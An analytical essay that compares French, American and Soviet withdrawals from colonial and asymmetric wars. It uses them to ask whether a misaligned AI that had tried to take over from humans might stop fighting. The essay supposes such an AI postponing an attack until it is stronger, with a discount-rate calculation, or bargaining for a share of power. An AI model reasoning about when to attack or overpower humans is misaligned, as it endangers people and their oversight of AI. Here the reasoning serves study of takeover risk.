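# War weariness of imperial powers and whether a misaligned AI could lose interest in fighting humans

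## What war weariness is and what it would mean for an AI to lose interest

Since 1945, several powerful states have given up wars against far weaker opponents without losing them on the battlefield. France left Algeria in 1962, the United States pulled its troops out of Vietnam in 1973, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989. Each still had the soldiers and weapons to carry on, but its public, army or leadership had become less willing to bear the burdens of the war. This decline in willingness while the means to fight remain is usually called war weariness.

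Some researchers worry that a future artificial intelligence (AI) could turn against humans and overpower them. If empires have abandoned wars they were able to continue, such a system might also stop fighting. But it might lack whatever made those empires weary.

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack examined wars that big powers lost even though their opponents had no means of invading them and so could not defeat them militarily. The big powers did not win militarily either. France gave up its war in Indochina after the Vietminh, the Vietnamese independence movement, destroyed a French force at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, even though only 3 per cent of the French troops in Indochina took part in that battle and the United States was bearing most of the war's financial cost.

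An imperial power's home country, or metropole, is the territory it rules from and can withdraw to. An asymmetric war is one in which one side is far stronger than the other and the stronger side's survival is not at stake. When France was defeated in Indochina, its forces could go home, whereas the Vietnamese were fighting in their own country.

Mack complained that many writers had described war weariness "without analyzing" it, and the phrase still has more than one meaning. *The War-Weariness Hypothesis* (Levy and Morgan, 1986) tested the idea that a war leaves a country reluctant to start another one for several years. Here, the phrase means reluctance to continue a war the country is already fighting, as with the American war in Iran. *Americans turn against Iran war* (AP, 2026) reported that in July 2026 most Americans opposed continuing the war and two-thirds said it had not been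 worthwhile.

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. In an AI takeover, such an AI would gain effectively all power against human wishes. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sketches why some people expect an attempt. On this argument, some future systems will probably be goal-driven, meaning they choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Many of them would seek money, technology and political influence, which help with almost any goal. Bales takes the argument seriously but guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Yann LeCun has called the threat "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think it is real enough to worry about.

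An AI needs no feelings to "lose interest" in this sense. It only has to stop selecting the actions that carry on the fight.

### A rule for when to stop

War weariness rests on a decision about whether to keep fighting. Roughly, a side continues as long as it expects to gain more from the next stretch of war than it would lose by fighting it, and more than it would gain by putting the same effort elsewhere.

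A side expects to gain G from fighting, at a cost of C, and could earn A by putting the same effort to another use. Fighting leaves it with G − C, the other use leaves it with A − C, and doing neither leaves it with zero. Fighting is the best option only if G is larger than both C and A.

Suppose a state values control of a colony at 100 units. Another year of war would use up 12 units, and the same effort put into industry at home would yield 15. The expected gain from another year of war is 100 times the increase in the chance of winning.

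| Added chance of winning | Expected gain (G) | Cost (C) | Earned elsewhere (A) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 | 12 | 15 | Fight on |
| 14 points | 14 | 12 | 15 | Leave, although the war still pays for itself |
| 10 points | 10 | 12 | 15 | Leave, even if there were nothing better to do |

The 14-point case is easy to overlook. The state leaves because it has something better to do, even though it is undefeated, would still gain more than it lost by fighting on, and values the colony as highly as ever.

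The table leaves out what the state has already spent because that is what economists call a sunk cost, one that cannot be recovered whatever the state does next. Suppose the state has spent 60 units on the war, and another year would cost 12 units and add 10 points, worth 10 units. Its total would be −60 if it stopped and −60 − 12 + 10 = −62 if it fought on. Had it spent nothing so far, the totals would be 0 and −2, so stopping is better by 2 units in both cases.

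Past losses are not in themselves a reason to stop or to continue. A state that has spent 90 on a prize worth 100 should still spend 12 more if that would turn certain failure into certain victory, even though the total would then be 102. Past losses do matter as evidence, since ten fruitless years are a good reason to expect little from the eleventh. But governments often treat the losses themselves as a reason to continue, so that the dead will not have died for nothing.

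The "next stretch" has to be long enough for the fighting to change something. If a siege needs two years, counting only the first will make it look worthless. The gain also has to include any harm that fighting on would prevent. In the 10-point case, suppose another year of war would also avert an expected loss of 8 from enemy attacks at home. The gain is then 18, which is more than both 12 and 15, so the state should stay in the war. An imperial power can usually treat the expected loss from such attacks as close to zero, because colonial rebels cannot attack it at home. It is much less obvious that an AI could do the same with humans.

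The rule partly matches how real governments behave. In *National Will to Fight*, a 2018 study for the US Army, McNerney, Connable and colleagues examined why some governments persist in wars and others stop. Their term "conditional will" describes determination that slowly weakens as success becomes less likely or the sacrifices grow, which is roughly what the rule predicts. The military sociologist David Segal, one of almost 70 officials and experts the RAND team interviewed, said a nation's willingness to fight depends on perceived threat, the likelihood of victory and the expected length of the war, all of which fit into the rule. The study also found that inflicting casualties sometimes strengthens an enemy's will, which fits less well. A side following the rule would not fight harder because of its losses unless they had also changed what it thought was at stake.

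### How cost reaches a decision

For war weariness to end a war, someone with the power to stop it has to register the harm it does, and often the people who suffer that harm don't make the decision. Mack distinguishes direct costs, meaning troops killed and equipment destroyed, from indirect costs, which are psychological and political, and argues that direct costs become strategically important only when they turn into indirect ones. So it matters a good deal how that could happen in an AI.

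Conscription and elections are the sources of war weariness that an AI most clearly lacks, since it has no citizens or voters. A draft puts the burden of a war on people who did not choose it, and an election lets them punish the leaders who did. Mack attributes President Johnson's decision not to run again to the domestic shock of the 1968 Tet offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam.

Casualties are a third source of war weariness that an AI would mostly lack. *Losing on the Home Front*, a University of Chicago working paper, draws on 26,776 survey respondents in nine countries that had troops in the international force in Afghanistan. It uses the chance timing of interviews relative to soldiers' deaths to measure how those deaths affected public opinion. Deaths increased both news coverage of the war and demand for withdrawal. When a major sporting match fell at around the same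 time, coverage dropped and the deaths had a significantly weaker effect on opinion. The effect therefore depends on people hearing about the dead, and an AI has no public to hear about its losses. It could lose machines and running copies of itself, but if it held backups, it might treat those losses much as a company treats broken equipment.

The financial strain of war, by contrast, would have a counterpart for an AI. In the imperial cases, tax rises and inflation made voters and interest groups question what the war was for. An AI has no taxpayers, but it would still need chips, electricity, factories and repairs, and it could not use the resources it put into fighting for anything else. It may even notice these losses more directly than a government does, because it would not need an angry public to point them out.

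It is harder to judge whether an AI could lose morale as an army does. Mack writes that in the last years in Vietnam, there were mutinies, widespread drug addiction and high desertion in American units, and soldiers murdered officers who were too keen on dangerous patrols. Some senior officers wanted to withdraw before morale collapsed completely. Copies of a program need not get tired or frightened. But if an AI relied on human collaborators, or on other AI systems with their own goals, those helpers could refuse to cooperate or change sides.

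Whether an AI could suffer from divided leadership depends on whether there is one AI or many. Mack argues that when humans fight a long war, the quarrels it causes at home become part of its political damage. Bales notes that a takeover might need several AI systems to cooperate, which they might not do. Their cooperation would depend partly on whether humans had anything to offer such an alliance, and on whether AI systems were better at making deals with each other than with people. Bales also suggests that some systems might care about human flourishing while others did not, and that those that cared might build safeguards for humanity. A coalition like that could split over a war in a way that a single system with a single set of goals could not.

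That leaves other aims going unmet, which I would expect to be the most widely shared channel if the word "I" were

 to stand for any agent with several goals and limited means. A government at war has less to spend on welfare, and Mack treats the argument over "guns or butter" as inevitable in a war that does not threaten the nation's survival. Almost any goal-driven AI would face a similar choice, as long as its resources were scarce. That condition may not hold for long. *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would not have to pick between the resources of Earth and those elsewhere, because it could take both.

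### Four ways to lose interest

An AI might stop fighting humans for different reasons, and an observer who saw only that the attacks had ended could not tell which.

The AI might no longer want control, which in the rule's terms means the value of winning has dropped to zero. This could happen if its goals changed, or if it had already met a satiable goal (one that limited resources can fully meet). This peace lasts as long as the AI's goals stay the same.

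Alternatively, the AI might still value control at 100 but switch to another project that now yields more for the same effort. This is the 14-point case from the table, and it is the closest match to an empire that leaves a colony to attend to problems at home. Fighting becomes attractive again if the other project runs out or if humans become easier to defeat.

An AI that is postponing an attack looks just as peaceful as one that has lost interest, but it still wants to win. Suppose 12 units of effort would add 20 points to an AI's chance of winning today, for a net gain of 8, while the same effort in five years would add 60 points, for a net gain of 48. If the AI can make only one attempt, its choice depends on its discount rate, which is how much less it values a result for each year of delay. At 10 per cent a year, the later gain is worth about 28 today, so the AI waits. Attacking now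 becomes the better choice only if the discount rate is above about 30 per cent a year.

Finally, the AI might settle for a share instead of fighting for everything. Suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of winning everything, worth 100, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. The AI can then expect 60 from fighting, and humans can expect 20. Any division that gives the AI between 60 and 80 leaves both sides better off than war would, so this is called the bargaining range. A deal in that range still faces a commitment problem. If the AI expects to grow stronger, humans have little reason to trust it to keep to the terms later.

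### Being ignored and being safe

Even a real and lasting loss of interest in fighting would not guarantee that humans would fare well. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, including by getting food and shelter. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the direction of civilisation. An AI with no wish to rule anyone might never actively dominate humans, but it could still incapacitate or disenfranchise them by taking over the land, energy or institutions they depended on.

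*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. It gives a reliable food supply as an example of what people ultimately need to keep control of. Humans have no quarrel with chimpanzees, as the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book points out, but have endangered them anyway by clearing the forests they live in.

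## How France left Algeria and the United States left Vietnam

Algeria was much harder for France to give up than Indochina because French law treated it as part of France and about a million European settlers lived there among some nine million Muslims. When the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954, the interior minister, François Mitterrand, said that in the Algerian departments "the only negotiation is war", as Mack recounts. Seven and a half years later, France granted the rebels everything they had first demanded and more.

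### A war France was winning

The French government enlarged its army in Algeria each time a smaller force failed to end the revolt. In May 1955 it recalled reservists for the first time and raised the force to 100,000, according to a chronology from the Institut Tribune Socialiste (1960). On 20 August, attacks in the north-east killed more than 100 Europeans. Ten days later the government recalled another 50,000 reservists and kept the 1954 conscripts in service. From 1956 it sent conscripts to Algeria in large numbers, which it had never done in Indochina, so the war now affected ordinary French families.

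The heavy burden of the war in Algeria was not enough, by itself, to make the French public want to stop. By 1957 France had 400,000 soldiers there. Time's *FRANCE* put the cost at nearly $4 million a day, or almost $1.5 billion a year. When polls over the previous two years asked the French to choose between Algerian independence and continued war, 70 per cent consistently chose war.

In the same year General Jacques Massu's paratroopers destroyed the FLN's network in the city of Algiers, and the FLN never regained the military initiative. But the paratroopers had used torture widely, and Mack thinks this did much to set off opposition in France. He thinks most French people turned against the war mainly because of the human, economic and political harm it did to France, rather than out of sympathy for the Algerians. Most cared no more for the FLN than most Americans did for the Vietnamese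 communists.

The war also wore out the French political system, and three governments fell between May 1957 and April 1958. France needed foreign money, and a loan agreement of January 1958 limited what Paris could do for the settlers (Connelly 2002, *A Diplomatic Revolution*). In May 1958 the incoming prime minister, Pierre Pflimlin, mentioned the possibility of negotiating with the FLN. According to the Musée de l'Armée, France's army museum, settlers responded with a huge demonstration in Algiers and, with help from some soldiers, set up committees to take charge. President René Coty then asked General Charles de Gaulle to form a government, partly because the army supported him. The war had brought down the Fourth Republic, but the people who forced the change wanted to keep fighting.

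### How de Gaulle changed course

The army, which had helped return de Gaulle to power, could block any settlement it disliked. According to *De Gaulle et l'Algérie* (Durez, 2021), most of the pressure to leave came from abroad. The United States thought independence was inevitable, and newly independent countries were denouncing France at the United Nations.

De Gaulle first tried to change his situation both at home and abroad. At home, a new constitution strengthened the presidency, and de Gaulle ordered officers out of the Algiers committees and replaced those closest to the settlers. Abroad, he proposed in September 1958 that France, Britain and the United States direct Western strategy together. Durez reads the proposal mainly as an attempt to win American backing in North Africa. When it failed, de Gaulle withdrew France's Mediterranean fleet from NATO command. President Eisenhower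 refused to give in to what he called blackmail.

On 16 September 1959 de Gaulle announced that Algerians would choose between secession, full integration into France, and self-government in close union with France, the option he plainly preferred. A month earlier he had told his prime minister, Michel Debré, that they had to think of the UN.

The army was doing well. Under a plan named after its commander, General Maurice Challe, it had closed the borders to FLN units based abroad and was wearing down those inside Algeria. But in a broadcast on 4 November 1960, de Gaulle praised the campaign while saying that it left the fundamental problem unsolved, and he spoke of an "Algerian Algeria" with its own government and laws. He added that if Algerians chose to break with France, France would not stay by force among people who rejected it. Time's *France Old Man New Course* noted that he no longer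 mentioned union with France as a possible choice.

De Gaulle's public statements are an unreliable guide to what he wanted. Time's *Algeria The Pep Talk* reported that earlier in 1960 he had toured army units and told their officers that France "must not leave". Settlers had just spent a week behind barricades in Algiers, and Durez thinks de Gaulle was trying to reassure the army.

De Gaulle then sought the voters' backing against the army. In a referendum on 8 January 1961, three-quarters of those voting in mainland France approved self-determination for Algeria. In Algeria, 42 per cent followed the FLN's call for a boycott, 39 per cent voted yes and 18 per cent voted no. Later that month, according to Connelly, de Gaulle told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he had held the referendum "to make a national decision to abandon Algeria".

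De Gaulle gave his bluntest reason for leaving at a press conference on 11 April 1961: "Algeria costs us, to say the least, more than it brings us." He asked why France should cling to costly and bloody possessions when it had itself to rebuild. This sounds much like the rule for when to stop fighting, but he also had a tactical reason to say it. The FLN had called off peace talks less than two weeks earlier, and it is harder to extract concessions from a negotiator who seems not to want what is at stake.

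De Gaulle had also come to doubt that Algeria was worth having even if France won. Connelly quotes him asking how "the French body" could absorb ten million Muslims who would soon be twenty million and then forty. If Algerians became full French citizens, they could move to the mainland and vote, and France would have to pay for their schools, housing and welfare. Victory would have brought this expense and fellow citizens de Gaulle plainly did not want, so the expected gain from fighting could be small even when the chance of winning was good.

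Challe was one of four generals who tried to stop de Gaulle. They seized Algiers early on 22 April 1961, and Challe vowed to hold Algeria "so that our dead will not have died for nothing". This was a sunk-cost argument, and his plan for continuing the war was weak. He wanted to crush the FLN in three months, but on the first day his fellow general Marie-André Zeller found that they had supplies for only two weeks.

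De Gaulle appealed to the nation on television and radio, and many conscripts heard him on their transistor radios and refused to follow the generals. Vaïsse, in *De Gaulle and Algeria*, notes that most of the army was not politically committed to French Algeria and was closer to public opinion in mainland France. The revolt collapsed within days. According to a Swiss diplomat's report in Dodis, a collection of Swiss diplomatic papers, the last paratroopers abandoned the government building in Algiers early on 26 April.

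Talks opened at Evian in May 1961, and France sharply reduced its forces in Algeria after the revolt, according to the Musée de l'Armée. The two sides signed the Evian Accords on 18 March 1962. On 8 April, 90.7 per cent of voters in mainland France approved them, according to the polling company Ifop (2018), but a group of diehard settlers and officers kept fighting.

### What France wanted instead, and what it kept

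According to Durez, France had sixteen divisions in Algeria in 1959 and only four in Europe. De Gaulle was demanding an equal say with the United States and Britain while contributing little to the alliance's defence. *Le Monde*, quoted in Time's *France Awaiting the Verdict*, warned that France could not play the part it claimed in the world while the wound of Algeria stayed open. Vaïsse links de Gaulle's growing impatience to his plan for a political Europe built on a Franco-German alliance.

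De Gaulle also wanted nuclear weapons and an army equipped to use them. At the same press conference where he complained about the cost of Algeria, he argued that France needed the means to defend itself as long as others could annihilate it (CVCE, *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle (Paris, 11 April 1961)*, 2012). But France had tested its first bomb at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, in February 1960, and planned to keep testing in the desert. It also had large investments in Saharan oil and gas and a major naval base on the coast at Mers el-Kebir.

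French planners at first hoped to limit the new Algerian state to the northern departments, without the Sahara. France gave up this aim during the talks. In return, the Evian Accords let France use its Saharan nuclear test sites for five years and the naval base at Mers el-Kebir for fifteen, and kept a privileged place for French companies in the oilfields. France carried out twelve of its seventeen Saharan nuclear tests after signing the accords, and left the naval base early, in 1968.

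France gave up governing Algeria but kept the parts that served its other plans for a few years. The case fits the 14-point row of the earlier table, in which a state leaves because it has a better use for the same effort. It also shows that a state can withdraw from some parts of a territory and keep others.

France did make concessions because it was in a hurry to leave. In March 1961 de Gaulle dropped his demand that the FLN stop fighting before talks began. At the first meeting, one of his envoys had insisted that France had the situation in hand, and an FLN representative had asked why, in that case, it had not finished the war on the ground. Vaïsse describes de Gaulle pressing his negotiators to settle quickly, which led to concessions that now look excessive. Once de Gaulle had decided that Algeria was a burden, every month of delay hurt him, while the FLN could wait.

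### What decided the Algerian case

Historians still disagree about what de Gaulle intended in 1958. Durez reports that most think he had given up on integration but hoped to avoid a complete break, perhaps through some form of association. Irwin Wall argues that de Gaulle tried to preserve French sovereignty until the end. Vaïsse points out that de Gaulle's choice of Debré as prime minister counts against an early plan for independence, since Debré had campaigned fiercely for a French Algeria.

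Connelly gives diplomacy the largest role. On 3 November 1960, the day before the "Algerian Algeria" broadcast, the French ambassador passed on a warning from Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, that the United States would not defend France at the UN unless de Gaulle restated his readiness to negotiate. On 15 November Herter asked for a firmer timetable, and the next day the French government announced the referendum. Connelly admits he can't prove that the American pressure caused the French moves. Both governments were planning around the coming UN debate, so they might have acted at the same times anyway.

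Vaïsse is more doubtful about American influence, which he finds undeniable under the Fourth Republic but much less clear under de Gaulle. Durez is closer to Connelly on the turn of September 1959, which he attributes to foreign pressure and France's weakening ties with its other African territories. But he adds that this pressure did not force a change. Paul Ély, the chief of the defence staff, also saw how much the Americans mattered, but he thought France should win them over by being a loyal ally and that independence would bring civil war.

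Public opinion probably did more to allow de Gaulle to leave Algeria than to force him to. In August 1958, a year before the self-determination speech, 41 per cent of the French already thought that Algeria would have to become independent and 36 per cent were opposed, according to a second retrospective from Ifop (2018). By April 1961, three-quarters favoured negotiating with the FLN. De Gaulle could not have faced down the army without that support, but no election forced him to act when he did.

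The financial cost of the war is the weakest of the explanations. France could afford the war in 1961, when its economy was growing quickly and its finances were in far better order than in 1958. But it could not keep most of its army in Algeria and also have the army, the alliances and the standing in Europe that de Gaulle wanted. If I had to pick a single cause, I would pick this conflict between his aims and the war, because it explains why he left Algeria during a period of military success.

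### How the United States turned against the war in Vietnam

The United States had no settlers in Vietnam and did not want to govern it. It was defending South Vietnam against communist guerrillas and North Vietnam, in large part to protect its own reputation. This made it hard to leave, because leaving would itself damage that reputation. In March 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, wrote in a memo that 70 per cent of the American aim was to avoid a humiliating defeat and only 10 per cent was to give the South Vietnamese a better life.

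The table combines the Defense Department's troop counts, the National Archives' record of American deaths, and Gallup's polls on whether sending troops had been a mistake.

| Year | US troops at year's end | US deaths in the year | Called it a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 184,000 | 1,928 | 24% (August) |
| 1966 | 385,000 | 6,350 | 35% (September) |
| 1967 | 486,000 | 11,363 | 46% (October) |
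| 1968 | 536,000 | 16,899 | 53% (August) |
| 1969 | 475,000 | 11,780 | 58% (September) |
| 1970 | 335,000 | 6,173 | 56% (May) |
| 1971 | 157,000 | 2,414 | 61% (May) |
| 1972 | 24,000 | 759 | – |

Even at its peak, the American force in Vietnam was only about a quarter of one per cent of the US population, as Mack points out, so the country was nowhere near running out of soldiers.

In November 1967 the American commander, General William Westmoreland, told reporters that the end was coming into view. Ten weeks later, in the Tet offensive, about 80,000 communist troops attacked more than 100 towns and cities across South Vietnam. They suffered heavy losses and held almost nothing for long, but the attack made it hard to keep believing that they were nearly beaten.

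The generals then asked for about 206,000 more men, roughly half of them for Vietnam. Clark Clifford, the new defence secretary, asked the military whether that would be enough and how long victory would take, and got no assurance on either point. To find the men, President Johnson would have had to call up reserves and raise more money during a run on the dollar. He sent only a small reinforcement. Mack notes that Washington had refused such a request for the first time, even though the military situation had got worse.

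Clifford's questions come very close to the rule for when to stop fighting. He was asking, in effect, how much another 206,000 men would add to the chance of winning, and nobody could tell him that they would add much.

### Leaving slowly

Even after the refusal to send more troops, the American force in Vietnam kept growing until April 1969, when it reached about 543,000. President Nixon announced the first withdrawal, of 25,000 men, that June.

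Nixon's policy of Vietnamization was to hand the ground fighting to the South Vietnamese army. This kept some chance of success while fewer young Americans were drafted and fewer died, which somewhat weakened opposition at home. Meanwhile, Nixon sent troops into Cambodia in 1970 and bombed North Vietnam heavily in 1972. Well over 100,000 South Vietnamese soldiers died between 1969 and 1973, but their families did not vote in American elections, so these deaths put less electoral pressure on Nixon. A government under pressure to end a war can therefore continue it for years by reducing its own people's losses.

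The Paris agreement of 27 January 1973 provided for a ceasefire, the return of prisoners and the departure of American forces within 60 days. It let North Vietnamese troops stay where they were in the South. The last American combat troops left on 29 March.

Congress cut off funding for the war only after American troops had left. It barred American combat operations in Indochina from 15 August 1973, which made it very hard to send the troops back. In 1974 it gave South Vietnam less military aid than the administration had requested. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, the United States stayed out, and Saigon fell on 30 April.

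### Casualties and support

The political scientist John Mueller, in *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam* (1971), looked for a pattern in how Americans had turned against the two wars. He compared poll results with the total number of casualties up to each date. In both wars, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total casualties rose tenfold:

fall in support ≈ 15 × log₁₀(later casualties ÷ earlier casualties)

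Support for a war falls by 15 percentage points when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000, and by another 15 when they rise from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second increase takes ten times as many additional casualties. Each doubling of casualties lowers support by about 4.5 points.

About 2,300 Americans had died in Vietnam by the end of 1965 and about 37,000 by the end of 1968, about 16 times as many. Mueller also counted the wounded, but the ratio is much the same if deaths and injuries rise together. His formula, in which support falls 15 points for each tenfold increase in casualties, gives a fall of roughly 15 × log₁₀(16) = 18 points. In Gallup's nearest polls, the share who did not think the war was a mistake fell 20 points, from 59 per cent in March 1966 to 39 per cent in February 1969. This close match does not independently test the formula, because Mueller derived the 15-point figure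 partly from these polls.

Under this pattern, further deaths reduce public support by less as the war goes on. A thousand more deaths would have lowered support for the Vietnam War by about 2.3 percentage points at the end of 1965, but by less than 0.2 points at the end of 1968.

Mueller's measure is a running total of casualties, so most of it reflects past losses that ending the war can't undo. If people treat that total as evidence of how the war is going, they may care mainly about whether the war can be won.

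Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued for something close to this in *Success Matters* (2005). They reanalysed existing polls and ran their own surveys during the Iraq war, asking Americans how many military deaths they would tolerate. The answers depended on whether people thought the war was right and, more strongly, on whether they thought it was likely to succeed. On this account, a public will bear heavy losses in a war it expects to win, but may give up after light ones if it sees no prospect of winning.

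Adam Berinsky and James Druckman objected in 2007 that cause and effect could be reversed. People who already support a war, perhaps because their party does, may tell a pollster that it will succeed. A survey that asks about support and expected success at the same time can't easily show which one causes the other.

Deaths rose from about 20,000 to 37,000 during 1968, the year of Tet. By Mueller's formula, the share of people who did not call the war a mistake should have fallen by 4 points. It fell by 7, from 46 per cent in December 1967 to 39 per cent in February 1969. The extra fall would fit with Tet having damaged hopes of winning, but it proves little because each poll could be off by about 3 points. The two accounts are also hard to tell apart in a war like Vietnam, where hopes faded as deaths mounted.

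### How long the public had to wait

A majority of Americans first called the Vietnam War a mistake in August 1968, and the last combat troops left four years and seven months later. Those calling the war a mistake had first outnumbered those who disagreed in October 1967, almost five and a half years before the troops left. More than 21,000 Americans died from 1969 to 1973, over a third of all the American dead. That count excludes deaths in the last months of 1968.

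The Algerian figures are less exact. The ceasefire came three years and seven months after Ifop's poll of August 1958, but that poll is an early marker, because people can think independence will have to come without wanting it. The ceasefire came only 14 months after the referendum of January 1961.

Combat and attacks killed 15,583 soldiers on the French side, or about 175 a month, according to an official count in the London Review of Books (1999). Accidents and illness brought the total close to 25,000. At 175 a month, roughly 7,500 soldiers would have been killed after the 1958 poll, including 2,500 after the referendum. Both numbers are probably too high, since the fighting had eased by the end. About a quarter of a million Algerians died in the war, and some estimates are much higher.

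Part of the delay came from leaders who still hoped for better terms, and de Gaulle also had to bring his own army under control. But public discontent with a war can also come from people who want to fight harder. In the New Hampshire primary of March 1968, Senator Eugene McCarthy, who opposed the war, did unexpectedly well against Johnson. Philip Converse and colleagues found that among McCarthy's voters, those who wanted a harder line against North Vietnam outnumbered those who wanted to withdraw by nearly three to two.

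## Withdrawals by rulers who faced no electorate

Voters in France and the United States could remove the leaders running the war. A misaligned AI would have no voters, so the Soviet war in Afghanistan is a closer comparison in that respect. No election could remove the members of the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, who were in charge of the war. They still brought their army home undefeated, but it took them three years and four months after they agreed that they should.

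### A short intervention that became a long war

Afghan communists took power in a coup in April 1978. They soon faced rural revolts and army mutinies, and their leaders began killing each other. In December 1979 the Soviet Union sent in about 100,000 troops, who killed the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, and put Babrak Karmal in his place. Soviet leaders expected little further fighting and thought the troops could soon leave, according to Radchenko, Braithwaite and colleagues (2012), in *H-Diplo Roundtable Review*. Instead the troops spent nine years fighting the mujahideen, rebel groups that the United States, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia supported.

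Some Soviet leaders had doubts early on. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, had pushed for the intervention in Afghanistan. But when protests threatened Poland's communist government in 1980, he said that the "quota of interventions abroad has been exhausted". Artemy Kalinovsky's *A Long Goodbye* (2009) dates the serious search for a way out to 1982.

At a Politburo meeting in March 1983, when Andropov was leading the country, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reported that the number of rebel groups was not falling and that about a third of Afghan districts were outside the government's control. He still opposed agreeing a withdrawal schedule with Pakistan. Andropov said that the real opponent was American imperialism and "that is why we cannot back off", according to minutes in the Bukovsky Archive's *Withdrawal from Afghanistan* (2016). He also reminded his colleagues that the Red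 Army had fought rebels in Soviet Central Asia until the mid-1930s, a comparison that could make three years of slow progress in Afghanistan look normal.

### Gorbachev's decision

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and within weeks ordered a review of the pros and cons of withdrawing from Afghanistan. Reform-minded advisers such as Georgy Arbatov wanted to leave immediately. General Valentin Varennikov, who ran the defence ministry's group there, reported in June that the rebels could win back any district his troops had cleared. The reformers and the generals disagreed about much else, but both thought the war was making no progress.

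In October Gorbachev secretly called Karmal to Moscow and told him that Soviet troops would be gone by the summer of 1986. Gorbachev said that to survive without them, the Afghan communists should return to capitalism and Islamic values and share power with their opponents. Karmal turned white and answered, "If you leave now, next time you will send in a million soldiers!" Gorbachev concluded that Karmal had expected the Soviet army to stay for a very long time, perhaps forever.

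On 17 October Gorbachev described this conversation to the Politburo and then read aloud from letters the public had sent to the party. Some were about crippled soldiers and grieving mothers. One blamed the Politburo directly and asked it to correct its mistake quickly, "because every day is taking lives". Nobody objected to leaving. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador to Washington, was in the room and remembered "reluctant silent agreement".

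At the party congress in February 1986, Gorbachev called the war a "bleeding wound" but gave no date for ending it. Eduard Shevardnadze, who had replaced Gromyko as foreign minister, later wrote that early drafts of the congress's main report included the withdrawal but the final version did not.

### A war the Soviet Union could afford

The day after the last troops left, the party leadership received the official count of 13,826 Soviet dead and 49,985 wounded, of whom 7,281 could not return to duty. A later book by the Russian General Staff gives 26,000 dead, and Kalinovsky could not establish why the two figures differ. On the official count, the Soviet Union lost fewer soldiers in nine years than the United States lost in Vietnam in 1968 alone. Far more Afghans died, and in January 1989 Shevardnadze spoke of hundreds of thousands.

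Soviet planners put military aid to Afghanistan and the expenses of the Soviet forces there at these sums:

| Year | Cost in millions of roubles |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 1,578.5 |
| 1985 | 2,623.8 |
| 1986 | 3,197.4 |
| 1987 | 4,116.0 |

Spending over the four years totalled about 11.5 billion roubles, which Kalinovsky considers only a small part of the military budget. He argues that Gorbachev could take his time withdrawing because the war was limited: the force never exceeded 120,000 troops, the army lost no major position, and the public knew little about the fighting in the early years.

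The rebels carried the war a short way across the Soviet border. In 1986 Pakistani intelligence officers trained Afghan commanders to attack railways inside the Soviet Union, and that December rebels attacked a power station in Soviet Tajikistan. After another raid in April 1987, the Soviet ambassador warned Pakistan of dire consequences if it happened again. Pakistan and the United States feared a wider war, and the raids stopped. Soviet leaders therefore had some reason to think they could live next to an undefeated enemy by threatening the state that armed it.

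The American Stinger, a portable anti-aircraft missile, can't explain the original decision to withdraw, though popular accounts give it much of the credit. The rebels first used it in September 1986, eleven months after the Politburo had agreed to leave. Soviet pilots adapted by flying at night, very low, or above its range, which made their bombing less accurate. The missile may still have made the war more unpleasant to continue.

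In the roundtable by Radchenko and colleagues, James Graham Wilson, a historian at the US State Department, objected that it is odd for Soviet leaders to have wanted an early exit if the war was so easy to sustain. Kalinovsky replied that they could sustain it without finding it desirable. As in the 14-point case, they had something better to do. Wilson also gave more weight to American sanctions and American support for the rebels. The war's yearly cost in roubles rose about two and a half times between 1984 and 1987, which slightly supports his view.

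### Always one more measure

After October 1985 Gorbachev tried to build an Afghan government that could survive without Soviet troops. In 1986 he had Karmal replaced by Mohammad Najibullah, the former head of the Afghan secret police. Najibullah then offered opponents a share of power under a policy called "national reconciliation". His own party resisted the policy, and the rebels showed little interest in it.

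*Politburo on Afghanistan* contains notes that Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy aide, took at a Politburo meeting on 13 November 1986. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said that Soviet soldiers had set foot on every square kilometre of Afghanistan, but that the enemy came back whenever they left. "We have lost this battle," he said, because most Afghans now supported the other side. Gorbachev admitted that his political, diplomatic and economic measures had made no progress either. He wanted half the troops out in the first year and the other half in the second.

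Soviet advisers added to the difficulty because they kept doing the Afghan government's work when they were supposed to make it independent. Shevardnadze complained at the same meeting that Soviet officials could not get used to dealing with a sovereign state. Karmal had been content to govern and leave the fighting to the Soviet army.

Gorbachev also lowered his aims. He told the meeting that the Soviet Union did not need socialism in Afghanistan, only a friendly, neutral neighbour without American bases. Akhromeyev confirmed that the United States would not send its own troops if the Soviet army left. This made it much easier to leave, because the Soviet Union could tolerate the worst likely outcome.

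### Reputation, sunk costs and hope

Kalinovsky first attributes the delay to Soviet concern about the country's reputation among its allies. The Soviet Union had spent decades supporting friendly governments and liberation movements in Africa, Asia and Latin America. In April 1986 Gorbachev told colleagues that they must "under no circumstances just clear out from Afghanistan", because this would damage relations with many foreign friends. In February 1987 he said people in India and Africa were worried and expected imperialism to go on the offensive if it won in Afghanistan.

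Gorbachev also weighed sunk costs. Braithwaite, a former British ambassador to Moscow, quotes him telling the Politburo that a million Soviet soldiers had passed through Afghanistan, apparently in vain. "So why did those people die?" he asked. General Challe had used almost the same argument when he tried to keep France in Algeria. Gorbachev, however, wanted to leave, though he worried about how the party would explain the war to the public. To that extent, grief at home gave him a reason to delay the withdrawal as well as a reason to carry it out.

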